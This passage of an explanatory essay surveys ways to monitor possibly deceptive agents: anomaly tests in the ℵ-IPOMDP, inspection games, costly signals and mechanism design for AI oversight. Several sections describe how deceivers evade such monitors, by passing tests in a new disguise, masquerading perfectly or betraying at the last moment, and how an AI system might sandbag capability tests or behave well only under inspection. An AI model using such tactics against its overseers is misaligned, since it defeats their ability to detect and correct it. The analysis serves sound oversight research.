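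### Four conditions for deception

Alon and colleagues call an agent's policy deceptive if it meets four conditions:

1. Incentive: the policy earns the deceiver at least as much as any other policy would.
2. False belief: for some part of the interaction, the victim considers a wrong type at least as probable as the deceiver's true type.
3. Effect on behaviour: the false belief leads the victim to act in a way that costs the victim and benefits the deceiver.
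4. Greater depth: the deceiver reasons more deeply than the victim, so the victim cannot recognise the policy as deception.

The cost in the third condition is the difference between what the victim earns and what it would have earned if it had seen through the deception. A victim that cannot see through the deception cannot calculate this, so Alon and colleagues use a substitute:

estimated regret = reward received − reward expected under the victim's current belief

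A victim can work this out itself and infer from a run of negative values that something is wrong. The incentive condition suggests the remedy, which is to respond in a way that removes the deceiver's gain, and with it the reason to continue. This defence is meant for cases where the deceiver has greater depth, although the war game showed that deception in general does not require it.

### A sender that pretends to be random

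The main test is an ultimatum game with 12 rounds. In each round, a sender gets one unit of money, called a dollar here, and offers the receiver anything from nothing to the whole dollar, in steps of 10 cents. If the receiver accepts, they split the dollar that way. If it refuses, both get nothing.

The receiver is in the monitor's position. It reasons at depth 0 and considers three types of sender. A random sender makes each of the 11 possible offers with equal probability and ignores the receiver's replies. The other two types are greedy. One insists on keeping at least 10 cents, and the other at least 50. A greedy sender starts with an offer close to zero. It then treats the last refused offer as a floor and the last accepted offer as a ceiling, so it offers more after a refusal and less after an acceptance.

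The receiver should refuse low offers from a greedy sender, because this pushes later offers up. Refusing a random sender achieves nothing, so the receiver should accept whatever a random sender offers. A greedy sender at depth 1 can foresee this, so it poses as a random sender by opening with a fairly generous offer and then cutting its offers sharply.

An earlier study of the same game, *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, gives the figures needed to follow the receiver's reasoning. The receiver initially assigns each type a probability of one third. It expects greedy senders to follow the exponential rule that the previous section gave for speakers, with λ at 100. Under this rule, each extra 10 cents makes an opening offer about 22,000 times less likely. The depth-1 senders in that study opened with 10 to 40 cents, then dropped to the lowest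 offer the receiver would take. Suppose one of them offers 30 cents, then 10 cents in every later round, and the receiver accepts.

| Round | Offer | Probability if random | Probability if greedy | Evidence for "random" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 cents | 1 in 11 | 1 in 11 trillion | 1 trillion to 1 |
| 2 | 10 cents | 1 in 11 | 1 in 22,000 | 2,000 to 1 |
| 3 | 10 cents | 1 in 11 | 1 in 22,000 | 2,000 to 1 |

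After one offer the receiver is practically certain that the sender is random. The low offers that follow do not weaken this belief, because a simple greedy sender would have offered nothing, while a random sender is as likely to offer 10 cents as 90. A random sender has a 1 in 14,641 chance of producing any given sequence of four offers, whether it is 30, 10, 10, 10 or 30, 80, 0, 50.

The trick works this well only because the receiver thinks greedy senders are so predictable. If λ were 10, the receiver's probability that the sender is random would be 59%, 36% and then 16% after the same three offers, and the sender could not cut its offers as much without revealing that it was not random.

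In the simulations by Alon and colleagues, the deceptive sender that insisted on 10 cents kept 40% more than the receiver expected, and the one that insisted on 50 cents kept 70% more. The receiver still believed it faced a random sender and did not change its behaviour.

### What Bayes' rule does not check

Bayes' rule ranks the models on the monitor's list against one another, but it does not measure how well the best one fits the behaviour. In the example, "random" beats "greedy" by a trillion to one and is still a very poor explanation. A random sender has about a 1 in 140 million chance of making 11 offers in a row of 10 cents or less. It would also pay the receiver $6 on average over the 12 rounds, while the sender in the example pays $1.40.

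The ℵ-IPOMDP (ℵ is the Hebrew letter aleph) adds the missing check. The monitor still forms beliefs and plans as in an ordinary I-POMDP, but after each round it also runs two tests on every type on its list, one based on the agent's behaviour and the other on the monitor's own reward.

The behaviour test has two versions. If a type's actions do not depend on what happened before, the monitor can compare frequencies. Let N(a) be the number of times the agent has taken action a in t rounds, and F(a) the probability that the type would take it. The behaviour is typical of that type if, for each action,

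|N(a) ÷ t − F(a)| ≤ δ × F(a)

A random sender should offer 10 cents about 9% of the time, and by round 12 the deceptive sender has done so 92% of the time. The tolerance δ has to be wide at first, because after one round any sender has made one of its offers 100% of the time. Alon and colleagues therefore let δ change as the game goes on.

Frequencies are a poor guide to greedy senders, because their offers depend on the receiver's replies. The monitor instead simulates 200 histories of how such a sender would have behaved. It compresses each of these, and the real history, separately with gzip, a common file-compression program. Repetitive sequences shrink more than varied ones, so the compression ratio is a rough measure of pattern. The real history passes if its ratio lies between the δ and 1 − δ percentiles of the simulated ratios. With δ at 0.1, for example, it fails if its ratio falls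 in the lowest or highest tenth of the simulated ratios.

The reward test works in a similar way. For each type, the monitor simulates the rewards it would have earned by following its own policy, and checks whether its actual total lies between the ω and 1 − ω percentiles of the simulated totals. A larger ω makes this test stricter, as a larger δ does for the compression test. The minimum totals for a random sender are easy to work out exactly:

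| Round | Offer | Receiver's total | Minimum with ω = 0.1 | Minimum with ω = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 cents | $0.30 | $0.10 | $0.30 |
| 2 | 10 cents | $0.40 | $0.40 | $0.80 |
| 3 | 10 cents | $0.50 | $0.80 | $1.20 |

The deceptive sender stops passing for random in round 3 at the looser setting and in round 2 at the stricter one. The two greedy types have already been ruled out by then, because neither would have paid 30 cents in the first round and the test rejects totals that are too high as well as too low.

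A type has to pass both tests in every round:

fₜ = fₜ₋₁ AND (behaviour test) AND (reward test)

Here fₜ is 1 if a type is still possible after round t and 0 otherwise. A type that has been ruled out stays ruled out, because of the assumption that agents do not change type during a game. While at least one type remains possible, the monitor acts on its beliefs as usual. When none remains, it concludes that the agent fits none of its models and switches to an out-of-belief policy, a response fixed in advance.

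### Making deception unprofitable

A monitor cannot predict an agent that it cannot model. But it can infer that an agent that reasons deeply enough to deceive it can also simulate it, and so can foresee both its tests and its out-of-belief policy, which is how it responds when behaviour fails those tests. The policy can therefore serve as a threat.

Alon and colleagues give the monitor a different policy for each kind of game. In mixed-motive games, where both sides can gain by cooperating, the monitor follows a "grim trigger" and refuses all cooperation from then on. In zero-sum games, where one side gains exactly what the other loses, it plays minimax, choosing the action with the best worst-case outcome.

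In the ultimatum game, the threat changes which offers are best for the sender. Without the tests, a sender that offers 30 cents once and 10 cents from then on keeps $10.60 over 12 rounds. If the receiver uses the reward test with ω at 0.1, it refuses every offer from round 4 and the sender ends up with $2.50. The sender does better by keeping its offers just above the minimum until the final round, when there are no later offers for the receiver to refuse. It still poses as random, but it pays out a little over $4 in total, about three times as much as before, and keeps more than $7.

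Grim trigger is harsh, because the agent's lapse may have been an accident, and a warning might have been enough if the two sides could talk. A monitor could also treat the alarm as a sign that it should reason more deeply. *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games* describes plans for agents that adapt their depth of reasoning to the partner and the situation. This would combine the second view with the first, since the monitor would use the tests to decide when deeper modelling is worth the effort. Alon and colleagues warn that it could also start a resource-intensive arms race, and that a clever opponent could manipulate the way the monitor learns.

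### Results in the ultimatum game

With δ at 0.1 and ω at 0.3, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. The deceptive senders still pretended to be random, but they paid more and varied their offers so that the sequence would not compress too well. They eventually failed the reward test. With δ raised to 0.3, the sender that insisted on only 10 cents set off the alarm after six rounds, and the ratio was still lower than without the tests. Across all settings, the reward test raised most of the alarms, although the behaviour test caught some repetitive senders early.

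The ratio measures how evenly the two sides share the money. It can improve while the receiver earns less, because neither side earns anything more once the receiver starts refusing. The results look weaker when measured by the receiver's own earnings, which Alon and colleagues compare with 10 cents a round, the amount they take a receiver to earn if it falls for the trick. Against the sender that insisted on 10 cents, the receiver earned more than this in most settings and twice as much in the best one. Against the sender that insisted on 50 cents, it earned more than 10 cents only when δ and ω were both 0.1.

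The second sender has very few options, because a random sender gives away half the money on average, and half is the most this sender will give. At most settings it either avoided the game or set off the alarm quickly. Alon and colleagues count this as successful deterrence, which is fair if the aim is to stop the deceiver from profiting, but a receiver that needs the income still goes without it.

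### False alarms

The tests often wrongly flag senders that really are random. Over the course of a game, the chance of a false alarm was below 50% with both δ and ω at 0.1, and it approached 100% at strict settings. With ω at 0.3, the opening offer has to be between 30 and 70 cents, and a random sender misses that range six times in eleven. A sender that passes is tested again in every later round, and a single failure flags it permanently.

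After a false alarm, the receiver refuses a partner that would have paid it 50 cents a round on average. Even at loose settings, its average earnings from random senders fell to about 40 cents. No setting worked best against all three senders, and Alon and colleagues found no way to choose a setting without some idea of which opponents to expect.

The tests gain the receiver at most about 10 cents a round against a deceiver and cost it at least about 10 cents a round against a random sender, so they are worth using only if deceivers are at least roughly as common as random senders. If one sender in ten were a deceiver and the rest were random, the receiver would lose about 8 cents a round by using them. A monitor that guards against a disaster can tolerate many more false alarms. In the inspection example, the monitor loses 1 unit from an inspection and 100 from a successful strike. It could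 respond to an alarm by inspecting every action, and a false alarm would then lose it 1 unit per action.

Outside a simulation, false alarms would probably be more frequent. The receiver in the game has an exact model of how each type of sender behaves, so it can attribute any mismatch to an opponent of a different depth. If a monitor's models were only approximate, honest agents would also fail to match them. Alon and colleagues suggest similar tests for language models, comparing a model's output with what would be expected in context and blocking people who use it for manipulation. They did not test this, and it would require a much better picture of normal output than a game with 11 possible offers does.

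Some of the errors look fixable. A depth-2 monitor lists only depth-1 agents, so it can raise the alarm at a depth-0 agent that it is able to model. Alon and colleagues propose adding all the lower depths to the list. They also propose replacing the pass-or-fail verdict with a measure of how well each type fits the observed behaviour, so that the monitor can respond mildly to weak evidence.

### Suspicion without a theory

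Alon and colleagues link these false alarms to paranoia. Psychiatrists have long suspected that a faulty sense of what is anomalous can lead to delusions of persecution. A monitor whose tests are too strict behaves similarly. It treats ordinary variation as a sign of hostility and withdraws, without working out what the other party might be planning.

Reasoning too deeply, as the previous section described, can lead to the same result. In *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, a depth-2 receiver took five rounds on average to recognise a truly random sender, compared with two for a depth-0 receiver. It did worse against simple greedy senders. It mistook their low offers for random behaviour and accepted them, so it never learned that refusing would influence the sender. A monitor that has switched to permanent refusal has a similar problem, because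 it no longer sees any behaviour that could prove the agent harmless.

People seem to have a more forgiving version of this mechanism. *A model of risk and mental state shifts during social interaction* (Hula, Vilares and colleagues, 2018) analysed a ten-round game in which an investor sends money to a trustee, the experimenter triples it, and the trustee decides how much to return. The game was played by 93 pairs, and 55 of the trustees had a diagnosis of borderline personality disorder. In their model, a player's irritation rises when the partner gives less than expected and falls when the partner gives more. An irritated player stops planning ahead and disregards what they have learned about the partner.

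The model with irritation explained sudden breakdowns that an earlier model had missed. In one pair, the investor stopped investing altogether after each of two poor returns. The earlier model produced these two breakdowns in 11% and 13.5% of its simulations, and the model with irritation produced them in 43% and 53%.

Hula and colleagues also simulated how trustees respond to an irritable investor. A trustee that knew the investor might be irritable made a generous return after the first sign of trouble, and cooperation recovered. A trustee that did not consider this possibility failed to restore cooperation, and both players ended up with far less than they could have earned. The ℵ-IPOMDP has the same weakness, because its threat of refusal deters only agents that foresee it. Other agents will trigger the refusal, leaving both sides worse off. A response that wears off, as irritation does,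 would do less harm after a false alarm, but it would also let a deceiver regain cooperation by behaving well for a few rounds.

### A bluffer that meets a deeper player

In the second game that Alon and colleagues simulate, the player that needs protection also deceives. The game uses one of two payoff tables, chosen at random, for 12 rounds. In each round, one player chooses a row and the other chooses a column. Each number in the table is the amount the row player wins and the column player loses.

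| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table 1, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Table 1, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Table 2, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Table 2, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The row player may know which table is in use, but the column player never does. Neither learns the score until the end, so the column player has to infer the table from the row player's moves.

Suppose that Table 1 is in force and the row player knows it. If the row player expects the column player to choose at random, it plays the top row, which is worth 2 on average, compared with 0.67 for the bottom row. A depth-0 column player correctly infers from this that Table 1 is in force and picks the middle column, where it loses nothing. A depth-1 row player exploits this inference by playing the bottom row, as an honest player would in Table 2. The column player then wrongly infers that Table 2 is in force,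 picks the left column and loses 4. In the simulations, the row player finished 7 points ahead on average.

A depth-2 column player recognises the bluff and picks the right-hand column, where the row player loses 2 points for playing the bottom row. The depth-1 row player cannot model an opponent that exploits its bluff, so it attributes the strange moves to chance and keeps losing.

The ℵ-IPOMDP stops this. The reward test is useless while the scores are hidden, but the frequency test shows the row player that no column player it knows would keep choosing the right-hand column. The row player then switches to minimax. It could lose 2 points by playing the bottom row but can never lose any by playing the top row, so it plays the top row, as an honest player would. The column player's best response is the middle column, and both score zero.

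The fallback works better here than in the ultimatum game because it ends the exploitation without destroying anything of value. But the tests protect whichever player is outmatched, even if that player began by deceiving the other. A hostile agent could run the same tests on its monitor, and it might notice when the monitor sets a trap, such as withholding feedback.

### What a deceiver can still do

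A deceiver that knows the tests can simulate them and choose the most profitable behaviour that passes. Alon and colleagues found that their senders did this, and describe it as a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. The senders never revealed their true type, and in effect used the tests to find a new disguise. In an earlier version of the paper, *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (2024), Alon, Barnby and colleagues concede that a deeper agent can manipulate the out-of-belief policy too, but claim that it has less freedom to exploit the monitor than before.

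The claim holds in the ultimatum game because a deceptive sender's low offers cost the receiver a little in every round. The receiver can measure the accumulated shortfall, and the sender has to keep it small. Alon and colleagues argue more generally that a deceiver must depart from typical behaviour at some point to gain anything, because otherwise it only does what the monitor has already prepared for.

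The war game from the first section is a counterexample. When a weak defender stands its ground, the enemy sees nothing unusual and gets the result it expects, so neither test would raise an alarm. Alon and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a perfect masquerade. They also warn that anomalies are harder to spot when agents behave erratically, since almost any action is then plausible for some type.

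The tests do no better for the monitor in the ten-observation example. An honest agent produces ten good acts in a row 60% of the time, so a patient hostile agent looks like a typical honest one. A spotless record would eventually become suspicious, but the share of honest agents with one falls below 1% only after 90 acts, and the hostile agent can strike long before then. The monitor's reward also does not fall short before the strike. The depth-1 monitor that wrongly ruled out hostility after withholding feedback would get no warning either, because the agent's good behaviour fits its model of an honest agent.

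An agent like this departs from typical behaviour only when it strikes. Alon and colleagues mention the danger of a last-minute betrayal, which they compare to the witch in Hansel and Gretel, who is kind to the children until she has them in her house. They say that the ℵ-IPOMDP should allow for it, but their tests check only what has already happened. The threat of permanent refusal, which deters agents that expect to profit from many more rounds, is also weakest in this case, because an agent that needs to succeed only once loses nothing when the monitor refuses to deal with it afterwards.

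## The view that the monitor should not rely on its beliefs about the agent

The third view, which comes from game theory, is that if the agent can influence what the monitor believes about it, safety should depend on a rule that works whatever the monitor believes. The rule must ensure that the agent can always expect to do worse by misbehaving than by behaving well, even after a long run of good behaviour.

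### The simplest inspection game

Suppose an agent gains g from a violation that the monitor misses and loses f if the monitor catches it. Good behaviour earns it nothing either way. If the monitor inspects each action with probability p, and an inspection always exposes a violation, then a violation is worth

(1 − p) × g − p × f

to the agent. This is zero or less when

p ≥ g ÷ (g + f)

With g = 1 and f = 9, the threshold is 10%. At that rate a violation is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, and at 11% it is worth −0.1.

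The formula does not depend on what the monitor believes about the agent. The inspection rate stays at 10% however many good acts the agent performs, so a hostile agent gains nothing by building up a good record. The belief-based monitor in the first section stopped inspecting after four good acts, and from then on a violation was worth the full 1 unit. The depth-1 monitor in the second section used the same formula to predict when a hostile agent would misbehave, whereas a game theorist would use it to decide how often to inspect.

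If inspections sometimes miss violations, the monitor has to inspect more often. The inspection rate multiplied by the chance that an inspection exposes a violation has to reach 10%, so inspections that expose half of violations have to cover 20% of actions. If they expose fewer than one in ten, even inspecting every action will not deter this agent.

*Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort*, a study motivated by the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, examines how to divide limited inspection effort between two parties. If each extra unit of effort adds more to the chance of detection than the one before, the inspector should pick one party at random and concentrate on it. If each extra unit adds less, the inspector should split the effort between both.

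### What commitment adds

As in the first section, the monitor loses 1 unit when it inspects and 100 units when a strike succeeds, and inspecting always stops a strike.

| | Agent complies | Agent strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor inspects | Monitor −1, agent 0 | Monitor −1, agent −9 |
| Monitor does not inspect | Monitor 0, agent 0 | Monitor −100, agent +1 |

If the two sides choose at the same time, neither can settle on a fixed choice. An agent that expects an inspection complies, a monitor that expects compliance skips the inspection, and an agent that expects no inspection strikes. In the only equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, both choose at random. The monitor inspects 10% of the time, which leaves the agent indifferent between striking and complying. The agent strikes 1% of the time, which leaves the monitor indifferent between losing 1 unit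 by inspecting and running a 1% risk of losing 100. On average, the monitor loses 1 unit per action.

Now suppose the monitor commits to an inspection rate and announces it first. If the rate is slightly above 10%, the agent's best response is to comply every time, and the monitor loses only about 0.1 units per action. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, proves a general version of this result. The inspector uses the same rate as before, and the inspected party earns the same as before but now complies instead of sometimes violating, so only the inspector benefits.

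The monitor has to commit in advance because once the agent complies, every inspection costs 1 unit and finds nothing, which gives the monitor a reason to stop inspecting. Von Stengel suggests randomizing inspections with a roulette wheel or another device whose odds the other side can verify. The idea that the inspector should move first goes back to Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game*. Maschler pointed out that an inspector can openly announce a random schedule, but the other party cannot openly threaten to break rules it has promised to obey. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) applies this idea to inspections that can raise false alarms, and concludes that the other party still complies under reasonable assumptions. *Inspection games*, a survey by Avenhaus, von Stengel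 and Zamir (2002), describes this kind of leadership as a natural fit for inspection problems, which also include tax audits and ticket checks.

### Two uses of minimax

A monitor can apply minimax, the previous section's fallback for zero-sum games, either to its own losses or to the agent's gains, and the two choices give very different results.

If the monitor minimises its own worst-case loss, it must inspect every action, at a loss of 1 unit each, because at any lower rate the worst case is that the agent strikes every time. If it minimises the agent's maximum gain, inspecting 10% of actions is enough, because at that rate the agent cannot gain anything. Von Stengel shows that equilibrium inspection rates are minimax in this second sense.

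Inspecting everything costs ten times as much as an announced rate of 10%, but it requires no knowledge of what the agent wants. In a zero-sum game the two calculations agree, since whatever the agent gains the monitor loses. (The next section explains why players in such games also ignore free messages.)

### Inspections that run out

Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, studied a game in which an inspector has a fixed number of inspections to spread over a longer series of events, such as seismic events under a nuclear test ban. The other side can count the inspections as the inspector uses them.

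Suppose there are ten periods and one inspection, again with g = 1 and f = 9. The inspector covers 10% of the periods, but this is not enough if the agent sees the inspection happen, because it can then safely violate afterwards. By von Stengel's formulas, the inspector's best schedule places the inspection in each of the first nine periods with probability 1/19 and in the last with probability 10/19. An agent that intends a single violation can then expect to gain 9/19, or about 0.47. If the inspector announces the schedule, the agent violates only if the inspection is used before the last period, which happens 47% of the time.

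The inspector could avoid this by hiding its inspections from the agent. Each period could then have a 10% chance of inspection, and a violation would not be worthwhile in any period. Deciding at random whether to inspect each action, independently of the others, also works because the inspections never run out, but the inspector then needs a budget that can vary.

Von Stengel also allows for several violations with different rewards, such as a series of thefts of nuclear material in which the last one completes a bomb. The best inspection rate depends only on how many periods and inspections are left, so the inspector doesn't need to know whether any thefts have already succeeded, which is what a thief would try to mislead it about. Von Stengel proves that this holds only if the penalty for each theft is proportional to its reward. If the penalty stayed the same while the reward grew, the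 inspector would have to estimate how many thefts had succeeded.

### Publishing the rules

An announced inspection rate deters violations because the agent knows the rate. An agent that wrongly believed it was 2% would violate. The monitor keeps secret only which actions it will inspect. Cryptographers have followed a similar principle since 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs advised that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy obtains the system. A belief-based rule does not meet this standard, because an agent that learns the rule knows when to violate.

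Publishing a rule can also expose flaws that its designers overlooked. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) models the choice between open and closed computer systems as a game among hackers. Good hackers report the flaws they find so that the owner can fix them, and bad hackers exploit them. In the model, only closed systems take money or effort to examine. Park and Park prove that, with enough hackers, a bad hacker is more likely to be the first to find a flaw in a closed system than in an open one.

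This is because secrecy mainly deters good hackers. Suppose finding a flaw is worth 2 units to a good hacker and 10 to a bad one, and examining a closed system takes effort equivalent to 3 units. Only bad hackers will then examine the closed system, while both kinds will examine an open one. Secrecy also reduces the number of people looking, but this protects the system only if nobody looks. If hackers choose independently and an average of five target a system, the chance that nobody does is below 1%.

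The result depends on good hackers who can examine open systems for free. The proof does not carry over directly if examining a system has even a small cost for everyone, although Park and Park believe that open systems are still safer in practice. A monitor's rules fit the model if outside researchers study them and the monitor's owner acts on their reports. If only the agent reads the rules closely, publishing them exposes their flaws to the agent and produces no reports. A monitor in that position should publish a rule only if it is simple enough to check thoroughly beforehand, such as a fixed inspection rate.

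The case for openness is also clearer for the monitor's rule than for the evidence it collects. In *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, Tian (2026) finds that better monitoring gives a system's designer more options, but disclosing everything learned from it is not always best.

### An attacker that knows the defender's rule

Equilibrium analysis assumes that a deceiver understands its observer. In *Deceptive Path Planning* (Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues, 2025), an attacker crosses a map towards one of two sites, and only the attacker knows which. At each step, the defender sends a batch of resources to one of the sites and cannot move it later. The attacker wants as few resources as possible at its real target.

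Rostobaya and colleagues look for a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side's strategy is a best response to the other's and the defender applies Bayes' rule to the strategies that attackers actually use. The defender's likelihoods therefore already allow for deception.

The defender's equilibrium rule is simple. At each step, it defends the likelier site with probability

new progress towards that site ÷ length of the step

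New progress is how much closer the attacker gets than it has ever been before. If a step of length 2 brings the attacker 1 unit closer than ever before, the defender picks the likelier site half the time. The attacker has to cover the whole distance to reach that site, and detours add no new progress. So if the site is 15 units away, the defender will put 15 units there on average, as many as if it had known the target from the start.

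The attacker's best response is to blend in some of the time. Suppose the likelier of two sites is the target 60% of the time. The 40% of attackers bound for the other site follow a route that is ambiguous at first. Attackers bound for the likelier site follow the ambiguous stretch of this route two times in three, which adds another 60% × 2/3 = 40% of all attackers. A defender who sees an attacker on that stretch can't tell which site is the target, but is correct to give each a 50% chance.

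In an example on a ten-by-ten grid with obstacles, this defender placed an average of 11.4 units at the real target. Rostobaya and colleagues compare it with a defender that assumes attackers take efficient routes and always protects whichever site currently seems more likely to be the target. The second defender placed an average of 11 units at the real target. It placed more than the first when attackers were heading for the less likely site (15 units instead of 6), but far fewer when they were heading for the other site (8.3 instead of 15). The overall difference is small, and there was none on a map without obstacles. But the attackers in this comparison were not specifically trying to exploit the second defender, and attackers that knew its rule could do at least as well against it as these did.

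The rule uses only the attacker's past positions, so the defender can apply it without calculating a belief. It also covers moves that no attacker should make in equilibrium. Bayes' rule is undefined for those moves, and the ℵ-IPOMDP would need its out-of-belief policy to handle them. The defender must still know which target is more likely at the start, and the rule guarantees the full 15 units only against an attacker with that target.

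### Evidence that is costly to fake

The attacker's detours take time, which limits how much it can deceive. Rostobaya and colleagues contrast this with computer networks, where false signals take little effort to produce. A monitor can look for evidence that a hostile agent would have to give up a lot to produce, an idea that the economist Michael Spence made famous in 1973 with a model of education as a signal to employers. Such a signal separates the two types if sending it would leave the hostile type worse off and the honest type better off.

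Suppose a monitor offers to trust any agent that first works for three days with every action open to inspection. An honest agent loses 1 unit per day from the delay, while a hostile agent loses 4 because it also has to give up its profitable side business. Being trusted afterwards is worth 5 units to the honest agent and 8 to the hostile one.

| | Cost of three days | Value of trust | Net gain |
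|---|---|---|---|
| Honest agent | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Hostile agent | 12 | 8 | −4 |
| Hostile agent planning a large strike | 12 | 30 | 18 |

The honest agent accepts and the ordinary hostile agent declines, so acceptance is good evidence of honesty. But the demand cannot separate honest from hostile agents if trust would let a hostile agent carry out a strike worth 30. To deter that agent, the monitor would have to demand more than seven and a half days, and an honest agent will not accept more than five.

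A trial can separate the two types only if the ratio of the hostile agent's costs to the honest agent's is greater than the ratio of their gains. Here a day costs the hostile agent four times as much as it costs the honest one, so the trial can work only if the hostile agent values trust less than four times as much as the honest one does. Costly signals are therefore least reliable against the agents with the most to gain from betrayal. A patient hostile agent with no side business is also a problem, because a trial costs it no more than it costs an honest agent.

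### Tests that an AI system can fail but not fake

Some evidence cannot be faked. An AI system can fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, but it cannot pass a test that is beyond its abilities. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) builds a theory of AI oversight on this asymmetry. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies which rules lead self-interested parties to a desired result. Here the designer does not know the AI system's goals or abilities.

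In their model of sandbagging, the right action is a number between 0 and 1, which the system knows and the designer does not. The system prefers to overshoot it by an amount called its bias. The designer can cap the system's actions. If the designer knew the bias, the best cap would be 1 minus the bias, or the highest action the system can take, if that is lower. Since the bias is unknown, the designer tests the system's abilities and sets the cap according to the score.

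This works perfectly if more capable systems are less biased. Systems with high scores then get looser caps, so strong systems have no reason to hide their strength, and weak systems cannot fake high scores. The designer therefore does as well as if it had known everything.

If more capable systems are also more biased, testing does not help. Suppose half of all systems can act up to 0.8 and have a bias of 0.1, while the other half can act up to 1 and have a bias of 0.4. The ideal caps are 0.8 for the weaker systems and 0.6 for the stronger ones. But if the designer set those caps, a stronger system would fail the test on purpose to get the looser one. The designer can do no better than to give both a cap of about 0.71, which requires no test.

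Bergemann and colleagues apply the same reasoning to track records, interviews and behaviour during training, all of which an agent can shape to get better treatment later. They prove that the designer loses nothing by considering only rules under which every type of agent does best by reporting honestly and then doing as instructed. The rules must also deter an agent from combining two tricks, such as hiding its abilities to gain freedom and then using that freedom to disobey. A monitor designed this way can still use evidence, as long as no type of agent gains by distorting it.

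### Limits that work without knowing the agent's aims

Fudenberg and Liang (2026), in *Friend or Foe*, go further by not trying to learn the AI system's aims at all. Their designer sets limits in advance and judges them by the best case, in which the system shares the designer's aims, and the worst case, in which it has the opposite aims.

Their main example is a medical treatment that would help 40 of 90 patients and harm the other 50, with each success counted as +1 and each harm as −1. The hospital can tell the AI system how many patients to treat, which is easy to check afterwards, but not which ones. It can also restrict the data the system sees.

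| | Patients treated | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full data | 40 | +40 | −40 |
| Restricted data | 15 | +15 | −5 |

With full data, a hostile system can pick out 40 patients whom the treatment will harm. With restricted data, it cannot identify any group in which fewer than a third would benefit, so at least 5 of the 15 treated patients benefit. A designer that gives the worst case a weight of 5/8 and the best case 3/8 would score full data at −10 and restricted data at +2.5. Fudenberg and Liang prove that with full data, every improvement in the best case makes the worst case worse by the same amount. Restricting the data helps because it can reduce the harm a hostile system does by more than it reduces the benefit a helpful one provides.

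The weight of 5/8 partly plays the role of a belief, because a designer who worries more about hostility will choose a higher weight. But the designer fixes it before the system acts, so good behaviour cannot lower it.

### Penalties that do not matter to the agent

The inspection formula depends on a penalty that the agent wants to avoid. If the penalty f is 0, no rate of random inspection below 100% will deter a violation. People fear fines and prison, but it is unclear what penalty an AI system would want to avoid.

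Bergemann and colleagues describe two ways to understand an AI system's preferences. They may be the rewards that shaped the system in training, although these are complex enough that nobody can say exactly what it ended up wanting. Or they may be just a compact description of consistent choices, as economists often assume about people. On the second reading, a penalty matters to the system if it reliably acts to avoid it, whatever happens internally. Experiments can then measure f, but a hostile system might act as if it minded a penalty in order to be inspected less often.

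Bergemann and colleagues add that a system can respond to inspection without understanding it. If developers retrain or remove systems whose misconduct they detect, the systems that remain will tend to be those that behave well under inspection. This selection could reduce misconduct in general or favour systems that misbehave only where oversight is weak. Random inspections that a system cannot recognise should make the first outcome more likely.

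Another possible penalty is the loss of future opportunities. In Tian's model, an agent has a reason to behave now because of the permissions it will receive later. This can deter an agent that wants to keep operating but, like the threat of permanent refusal in the previous section, not one whose plan ends with a single attack.

### Violations that cannot be undone

Random inspection also fails when the gain is large enough. With f at 9, the threshold is 10% for a gain of 1, 92% for a gain of 100, and 99% for a gain of 1,000. If the violation is also irreversible, catching the agent later does not help.

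The usual reply is that the monitor can sort actions instead of agents, checking every irreversible action before it takes effect and inspecting the rest at random. If one action in a hundred is irreversible and the random inspection rate is 10%, the monitor inspects 10.9% of all actions instead of 10%. This rule still doesn't depend on any belief about the agent, but the monitor has to recognise which actions are irreversible, and an agent may be able to cause a disaster through steps that each look harmless on their own.

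### Effort spent on honest agents

If an announced inspection rate deters every violation, inspections never find one. If nine agents in ten are honest, nine inspections in ten fall on agents that would not have struck even without inspections. A monitor that knew which agents were hostile could inspect only those, and use an average of 0.01 units per action instead of 0.1.

If hostile agents are rare enough, even a 10% inspection rate is too high. Suppose fewer than one agent in a thousand is hostile, and the hostile ones attack at every opportunity. The monitor would then lose less than 0.1 units per action by never inspecting. So it still needs a prior to decide whether inspection is worthwhile, but it can choose that prior before the agent acts.

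*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) defends relying more on beliefs about the agent. It proves that handing every decision to an AI system is rational only if the system's values are almost perfectly aligned with one's own, but argues that delegating in particular contexts can make sense with much less alignment. Such selective delegation avoids much unnecessary restriction. But someone has to judge how well aligned the system is in each context, and the main evidence is often the system's own behaviour.

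A compromise is to let the monitor's beliefs raise the inspection rate but never lower it below the deterrent level. An agent with a spotless record would still be inspected 10% of the time, and one that looked suspicious would be inspected more often. A hostile agent would gain nothing by looking good. But if the monitor's budget is fixed, the agent could gain by making others look bad, unless the monitor reserves enough inspections to keep every agent's rate at 10% or higher.

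### Payoffs are beliefs too

The most serious objection is that g and f are guesses about what the agent wants, and a small error in them can greatly increase the monitor's losses. At 10% inspection, an agent that gains 1 from a violation is just deterred. If the true gain is 3, the expected value of a violation is 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 9 = 1.8, so the agent will commit one every time. Nine in ten violations will succeed, and the monitor will lose about 90 units per action instead of 0.1.

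Extra inspections protect against small errors with little loss to the monitor. If it doubles the inspection rate to 20%, it loses another 0.1 units per action and deters any agent that gains up to 2.25. Inspecting half of all actions deters agents that gain up to 9. A monitor that makes no guess about the agent can follow the first use of minimax and inspect everything, losing 1 unit per action.

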